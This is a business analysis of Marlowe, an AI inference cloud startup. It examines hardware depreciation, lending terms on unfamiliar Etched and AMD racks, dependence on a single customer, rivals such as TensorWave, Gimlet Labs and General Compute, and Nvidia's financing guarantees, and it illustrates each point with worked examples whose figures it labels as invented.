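Companies account for the falling value of equipment through depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years they expect to use it. Charles Fisher, the chief financial officer of the cloud company Lambda, told The Information's panel that GPUs depreciate over an estimated six years, whereas cable networks last for decades. Fisher argued that lenders worry too much about how quickly GPUs depreciate. Robbins agreed, saying that Nvidia's V100 and A100, which date from 2017 and 2020, still earn good returns.

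Their experience is relevant, but it comes from the most widely used accelerators. An old A100 can run almost any model because so much software supports it. If Etched's engineers moved on to later generations and stopped adapting new models to the first-generation rack, it could become useless while its circuits still worked.

A shorter hardware life would greatly increase a cloud company's costs. The episode summary for Sekar and Lyons' *Gimlet's Cross-Vendor Inference Cloud*, a podcast interview with Gimlet, puts hardware at around 70% of most neoclouds' annual costs. Gimlet competes with those companies, so its estimate may be unfair to them. If a cloud company has yearly costs of $100 million, of which $70 million is depreciation over six years, cutting the equipment's life to four years would raise depreciation to $105 million and total costs to $135 million. That 35% increase would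 cancel out a good part of the saving Marlowe hopes to make by tuning its machines.

### Resale value, and loans on unfamiliar chips

If the customer stops paying, the lender has to find another tenant or sell the racks. Nvidia's GPUs are the easiest to sell, because many data centres and programmers already use them. Lenders also have some experience with them. In 2023, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with Nvidia H100s as security. AMD's GPUs have fewer potential buyers, though OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans for Helios should help create a market for used racks.

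There is probably little or no used market for Etched's racks yet, and anyone who bought one used would also need Etched's software, spare parts and perhaps its engineers. A cautious lender might assume the racks are worth very little without Etched's support and rely almost entirely on the customer's contract.

The table shows how this could affect a loan for $500 million of equipment, repaid in four equal yearly payments. The percentages lent and the interest rates are invented.

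| | Widely used GPUs | Unfamiliar racks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the price lent | 80% | 60% |
| Interest rate | 10% | 14% |
| Marlowe's own money | $100 million | $200 million |
| Yearly payment | $126 million | $103 million |
| Total interest | $105 million | $112 million |
| Still owed after two years | $219 million | $170 million |
| Resale price needed to clear the debt then | 44% of the original | 34% of the original |

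On the harsher terms, Marlowe would pay more interest even though its loan would be $100 million smaller. It would also have to put in twice as much of its own money, so $200 million of the seed round could support one such site instead of two. Marlowe could offset this if unfamiliar racks were cheap enough. If they cost $300 million for the same output, Marlowe would need $120 million of its own money on top of a 60% loan, close to the $100 million it would need for the more familiar GPUs.

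A chipmaker's guarantee could move a loan from the right-hand column towards the left, because the chipmaker would bear more of the loss if nobody wanted the racks. The resale market would still be as thin as before.

### One large customer

If the coding company cancelled its contract or stopped paying, most of the first site could have no income while loan payments were still due. The other two customers would help only if they had agreed to take enough capacity.

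Fisher says lenders exaggerate the industry's dependence on a few buyers, noting that Lambda has more than 10,000 customers in its public cloud business. But those customers bring in only about a third of Lambda's revenue. Small customers also may not commit for long, and a lender can't easily examine thousands of them. One take-or-pay contract with a financially strong company could support a larger loan than thousands of monthly accounts. Marlowe's customer concentration is more worrying because nobody outside the deal knows how financially strong the customer is or how long it has committed.

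### The case for starting small

If the Etched racks fall short, Marlowe will lose far less on a 20-megawatt site than it would on a 200-megawatt one. It can also wait to choose the hardware for later sites, which matters because new accelerators appear every year. A record of steady output and on-time payments should help it borrow more cheaply next time.

But engineering takes a larger share of income at a small scale. If Marlowe's 30 employees cost a total of $15 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 7.5% of the income from the 20-megawatt site in the loan example, but 0.75% of the income from ten such sites. Marlowe will also have less bargaining power with suppliers than a company that orders thousands of racks. During a shortage, larger rivals can sign up Marlowe's potential customers while it is still proving its idea.

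Boroditsky says Nebius looks for sites, customers and money at the same time because data centres take so long to build. Marlowe's schedule will force it to do much the same. If the Etched site opens at the end of December, lenders will have three to six months of results before the AMD site is due, and Marlowe will have to order many of the AMD racks before then. Those results could show that Marlowe can run a data centre and collect payments from its customer, but lenders would learn little from them about the output or resale value of Helios. The AMD loan will probably depend more on who has agreed to rent that site and whether AMD will share the risk.

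## Rivals, suppliers and Nvidia's response

Marlowe would own racks and the expertise to run them, both of which several competitors already have. It doesn't make chips or own the models its customers run, so its profit depends on whether chipmakers and customers keep finding it easier to deal with Marlowe than with each other.

### Three close rivals

TensorWave, founded in Las Vegas in December 2023, rents out only AMD GPUs. Entrepreneur Loop's *How TensorWave Challenges Nvidia with a $350M All-AMD Bet*, a rather promotional profile, reports that it has 8,192 MI325X GPUs online and runs data centres in Pennsylvania, Arizona and Florida. Its engineers already tune customers' work for AMD hardware, which is much of what Marlowe promises to do at its own AMD site. By the earlier estimate, a 50-megawatt Marlowe site would hold 18,000 newer GPUs, more than twice as many as TensorWave's cluster.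 But TensorWave has secured more than 2 gigawatts of long-term data centre capacity and wants 100,000 GPUs running by next year. Even if it falls far short of that target, it will buy more AMD chips than Marlowe. Investors valued it at only about a third more than Marlowe, although it already had paying customers.

Gimlet Labs sells software that splits a model's work across chips from different makers. It has published large speed gains from running a draft model on d-Matrix hardware. Customers can use Gimlet's cloud or have Gimlet manage the software in their own data centres. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet Labs raises USD $300m in Andreessen-led round*, reports that the company claims billions of dollars in contracted revenue and that its customers include one of the top three AI laboratories and one of the top three cloud companies, neither of which it names. In March its yearly revenue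 was in the tens of millions of dollars, so most of the contracted money must be for computing it has yet to deliver. Gimlet is also designing a server without a motherboard for use outside data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs nabs $300M for its disaggregated inference platform* (2026).

General Compute, based in San Francisco, works most like Marlowe. It buys inference chips from Cerebras, SambaNova and Positron AI, installs them in rented data centre space and runs them. Customers can rent whole machines or buy a guaranteed number of tokens per second. In its October announcement, the company advertises results up to 40 times faster than GPUs in the headline but up to 20 times faster further down, so its speed claims need the same caution as Marlowe's.

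One customer accounts for more than $100 million of General Compute's annual recurring revenue, according to Nexithon Technologies' *General Compute Raises $100M to Sell Inference by the Token* (2026). General Compute's first major sites don't open until early 2027, so most of that is probably money the customer has agreed to pay but hasn't yet paid. Investors valued the company at $60 million in May and $800 million five months later.

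| | Marlowe | TensorWave | Gimlet Labs | General Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Etched, then AMD | AMD only | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Arm, Cerebras and d-Matrix | Cerebras, SambaNova and Positron, plus GPUs |
| Main assets | Racks it plans to buy | GPUs in three data centres | Software and its own cloud | Chips in rented space |
| Latest round | $277 million, November 2026 | $350 million, June 2026 | $300 million, September 2026 | $100 million, October 2026 |
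| Valuation | $1.15 billion | $1.55 billion | $3 billion | $800 million |
| Total from investors | $277 million | About $493 million | $392 million | At least $100 million |
| Customers | Three, unnamed | Fireworks AI and Luma AI, among others | Unnamed; a leading AI laboratory and a leading cloud company | One very large customer, unnamed |
| Stage | First site due December 2026 | Operating | Operating and expanding | First major sites due early 2027 |

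General Compute also has a loan facility of up to $400 million from the investment firm Upper90. General Compute says it starts at $100 million and grows with customer demand. The deal is encouraging for Marlowe because it shows that at least one lender will finance unfamiliar chips. But a rival with a smaller valuation has now announced borrowing before Marlowe has.

Marlowe and General Compute will probably compete for the same work. General Compute said in September that the first use for its Cerebras machines is coding agents, and Marlowe's first site will mainly serve a coding company. General Compute may also find it easier to open new sites quickly, because its SambaNova systems are air-cooled and take only weeks to install, while Etched's liquid-cooled racks need more preparation.

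Gimlet and Marlowe share an investor, Eclipse, which took part in Gimlet's $80 million round in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Multichip inference cloud startup Gimlet Labs receives $80M* (2026). Eclipse later led Marlowe's first round, and Eclipse's founder chairs Marlowe. No published account describes any cooperation between the two companies or how Eclipse handles their competing interests. Overlaps like this are common in the field. Altimeter has invested in both Marlowe and Volta, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's hardware, and Andreessen Horowitz has backed Etched, Gimlet and Volta.

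### Ways around Marlowe

Chipmakers can sell computing capacity themselves. Groq, which began as a designer of inference chips, built GroqCloud, which lets developers use its chips over the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI inference race accelerates with new sovereign cloud strategies* (2025). Cerebras also runs its own cloud while supplying General Compute. A chipmaker that does this keeps the profit Marlowe hopes to earn and learns directly what customers need, but it must finance data centres and compete with its own buyers. That is a good reason for Etched to stay out of the business while it is still trying to deliver its first racks.

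Large cloud companies can design their own accelerators. Amazon has multi-year commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI to use its Trainium chips, according to Sacra's *Etched as Benchmarking Leverage*. Those customers get an alternative to Nvidia from a company that already has buildings, power and thousands of engineers. Amazon won't sell Trainium chips for Marlowe to install in its own racks, so Marlowe's promise to use the best chip for each task can cover only chips that are for sale.

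AI laboratories can also buy directly from Marlowe's suppliers. OpenAI, for example, has ordered Helios from AMD. AMD let OpenAI earn AMD shares as it installs the hardware, and Tom's Hardware notes that AMD gives up no equity until the performance is proven. Marlowe can't offer anything comparable, and a laboratory of OpenAI's size doesn't need a 30-person company's help to make AMD's GPUs work.

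Sacra expects Etched's direct buyers to be less committed, because the few companies large enough to test a new rack also have their own chips and may use Etched mainly to get better prices from Nvidia. If so, Etched needs customers who will fill data centres with its machines and keep ordering, and Marlowe is more valuable to it than a famous laboratory running a small trial.

Software companies could make the intermediary unnecessary by helping customers use whatever chips they have. Gimlet's managed service already does this. Callosum, a London startup, also makes software that spreads AI work over different chips, though Fortune reported that it planned to build some of its own hardware infrastructure. Both companies are moving into hardware, which suggests that software alone doesn't solve the customer's problem. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes the same point in explaining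 why it invested in Gimlet. Cerebras and Nvidia machines need cooling water at different temperatures, so an operator who wants both in the same hall has to change the plumbing as well as the code.

These alternatives leave Marlowe with customers that are big enough to fill much of a site but don't want to run one. In the earlier loan example, such a customer paid $200 million a year, and Marlowe had $24 million left after its costs and loan payment. If the customer could raise the same $100 million of equity, borrow on the same terms and run the racks as well as Marlowe, it could keep that $24 million, so it has more reason to try as Marlowe's earnings rise.

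### Nvidia's case

Nvidia argues that buyers should compare the cost of tokens rather than the price of chips. A faster machine can cost more and still produce cheaper tokens, and its owner earns more from a building with a fixed power supply. In 2024 Huang claimed that a competitor's chips could be free and still not be cheap enough.

Some of the report's earlier figures provide a rough test of that claim. If a complete Nvidia site costs $50 million per megawatt and the building accounts for $12 million, free chips would save $38 million. In SemiAnalysis's agent test, at the lowest required speed, Nvidia's GB300 produced 1.76 times as many tokens per megawatt as AMD's MI355X. If the Nvidia megawatt earned $10 million a year, the AMD one would earn about $5.7 million. Over four years the difference comes to

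4 × (10 − 5.7) ≈ $17 million.

Free AMD chips would therefore be well worth having. Huang's claim would hold only if a megawatt of Nvidia chips earned about $22 million a year or more, or if the rival chip was much worse than AMD's. But he is right in the weaker sense that an operator can lose money by choosing the cheaper chip when power is scarce and customers will buy every token.

Nvidia also aims to release a new data-centre platform every year. By the earlier calculation, Rubin produces about 25% more tokens per dollar than the GB300. If each new generation brought the same gain, Nvidia's output per dollar would almost double in three years:

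1.25³ = 1.95.

An operator that started with a twofold advantage and didn't improve would lose nearly all of it before it finished repaying a four-year loan. Better software would slow the loss. Marlowe could also put newer chips in its later sites, but it would still owe money on the old chips.

Yearly releases could reduce the resale value of Nvidia's GPUs, which is its other selling point. If prices follow output, a new machine that produces 25% more tokens per dollar makes an older one worth about 20% less. After two years at that rate, the older machine would be worth 64% of its original price, still above the 44% needed to clear the debt in the earlier example of a loan on widely used GPUs. But older machines also use more power per token, and prices could fall faster if many operators sold at once. The law firm BCLP warns lenders against treating a rack of GPUs like a toll road, because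 it doubts that the income from computing will last through several changes of technology.

Nvidia's software supports the other three arguments, because early support for new models lets an owner start earning sooner and helps old GPUs keep their value. Automated porting threatens the software argument most. Cheaper kernel writing would do less to reduce Nvidia's advantages in supply and money.

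### Nvidia's inference chips

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's inference technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion, roughly what investors later said Etched was worth. Groq said it would remain a separate company and keep GroqCloud running.

The result is LPX, the Groq-based hardware that Nvidia already pairs with its Rubin GPUs. Nvidia argues that continuously running agents need both high total output and quick responses, and that the two machines together provide both. Buyers can therefore combine different types of chip from a single supplier, which designs the connections, writes the software and takes responsibility when something fails.

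Even if different tasks do need different chips, Nvidia can sell more than one kind, which is a serious problem for Marlowe's argument about specialised hardware. Marlowe would have to show that Etched's or AMD's hardware is better or cheaper than Nvidia's combination of chips, which is much harder than beating identical GPUs. Marlowe could buy Nvidia's combination for a later site, but every other cloud company could buy it too.

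Nvidia may also have a stake in Etched, if Deutscher's report about the July round is right. A small shareholding wouldn't give Nvidia control, but the Groq agreement shows how quickly an independent chipmaker's best engineers can move to Nvidia. A similar deal with Etched would leave fewer people to support the racks at Marlowe's site.

### Chipmakers' money in the clouds

Marlowe could appeal to customers as a neutral choice if, as is often claimed, many neoclouds are tied to one chipmaker that owns shares in them. The chipmaker gains when such a company buys its chips, and it may influence which chips the company considers. Customers who ask for the best hardware might then get that chipmaker's chips even when another's are better.

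TensorWave fits this description best. It uses only AMD GPUs, and AMD's venture arm co-led its latest round and helped lead the one before. But TensorWave had built its business around AMD before those investments, so AMD was rewarding its choice of chip and probably didn't cause it. Vultr is a counterexample. AMD's venture arm co-led its $333 million round, according to Entrepreneur Loop, but Vultr rents out Nvidia's B200 as well as AMD's MI355X.

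The Next Web's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation* reports that Nvidia had made more than $40 billion in AI equity investments this year. Volta, founded in 2026 by two former infrastructure executives from the investment company Brookfield, raised $300 million, about as much as Marlowe, in a round that included Nvidia. It also lined up $5 billion in financing, 18 times Marlowe's total funding, to help customers afford Nvidia's hardware. Volta says it has a six-year, $10 billion contract with an unnamed AI developer.

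Revenue guarantees can tie a cloud company to Nvidia more closely than share ownership does. Nvidia must pay CoreWeave up to $6.3 billion for any unsold capacity through 2032, according to Finviz's *CoreWeave's $6.3 Billion Backstop Deal With Nvidia*. Network World's *Nvidia’s next move?* describes similar promises of minimum revenue to other neoclouds.

Suppose a lender with a guarantee advances 90% of the price of $500 million of Nvidia equipment at 7% interest. The operator needs $50 million of its own money, compared with $100 million in the earlier example for widely used GPUs without a guarantee and $200 million for unfamiliar racks. With $277 million, it could support five sites with the guarantee, two without it, or one with unfamiliar racks. These loan terms are invented, but they show why a cloud company might choose Nvidia even if another chip produced slightly cheaper tokens.

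The total is large, though published figures measure different things. The State of AI cites a spring filing in which Nvidia capped its exposure from guaranteeing partners' leases at $3.5 billion, and reports that a later filing raised it about thirtyfold. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a higher figure for October, which presumably includes other kinds of commitment. BCLP writes that Nvidia has also signed memoranda of understanding for independent financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Such memoranda usually don't oblige anyone to provide the money.

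Fortune (2026) explained in August how such a platform would work. As with a loan for a single site, a separate company would hold the equipment and borrow against the customer's payments. Investment firms such as Apollo and KKR would then place the debt with insurers and pension funds. Nvidia would receive payment for its chips at the start, while the investors would be repaid over time from the customer's rent. According to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026), Nvidia would partly back the debt and so bear some of the risk.

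The documented deals show that chipmakers have invested in many clouds and that Nvidia's guarantees give their recipients a strong financial reason to keep buying from it. But a shareholding doesn't always lead to exclusivity, as the Vultr example shows. Marlowe also depends partly on chipmakers, although none appears among its published investors. It will rely on Etched for every accelerator at its first site and may need AMD's financial help with its second.

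Critics call Nvidia's arrangements circular because the company helps pay for its customers' purchases. If demand fell, Nvidia could lose sales and have to honour its guarantees at the same time. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported in October that investors were worried about neoclouds' debts. The failure of some Nvidia-backed rivals might not help Marlowe, because new owners could buy their GPUs cheaply and rent them out for less. Marlowe would then have to match the lower prices while repaying loans on new racks.

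### The case for a neutral first customer

Marlowe's best reply is that a new chipmaker needs an early buyer that can run its machines well, and customers need someone else to take the risk that the machines don't work. Peddie similarly argues that Marlowe gives chipmakers a route to market. Two chipmakers' decisions not to do all of this work themselves support the argument. Positron's chief executive called General Compute a way to get Positron's design into more customers' hands, and Tensordyne, another maker of inference systems, plans to reach customers through the cloud company Cirrascale.

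The value of taking the risk can be put into numbers, all of them invented. A company spends $100 million a year on inference. An unfamiliar chip would save it $30 million if everything worked, but a failed move would cost $60 million in delays and replacement computing. With a 25% chance of failure, the expected gain is only $7.5 million:

0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 60 = 7.5.

Many managers would decline. Marlowe could instead guarantee the company a saving of $15 million and bear any losses. When the chip worked, Marlowe would keep the other $15 million. When it failed, Marlowe would lose $75 million. At a 25% chance of failure it would lose $7.5 million on average, but if its engineers could cut the chance to 10%, it would make $6 million:

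0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 75 = 6.

The arrangement is profitable only if Marlowe is better than its customers at making new chips work, and Marlowe needs enough money to survive the failures. One $75 million loss would use up more than a quarter of the seed round, and with only two sites Marlowe can't spread its risks the way an insurer does. It could ask the chipmaker to share the loss, since a successful site would help the chipmaker sell to others. Marlowe hasn't disclosed whether its contracts with Etched, AMD or its customers divide the risk.

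Neutrality would help Marlowe most when a customer wasn't sure which chip to choose. Marlowe could run the same model on Etched's and AMD's machines and recommend the better one, whereas TensorWave can recommend only AMD's. But Gimlet and General Compute can make much the same offer with more kinds of chip, so Marlowe would have to compete with them on results.

Marlowe may also be useful to any one supplier only briefly. Once Etched's racks have run reliably for a year, larger cloud companies can buy them with more confidence, and Etched will have less need for a small first customer. Marlowe would then have to find the next promising chip and get it working before its rivals did, while its money was still tied up in Etched's.
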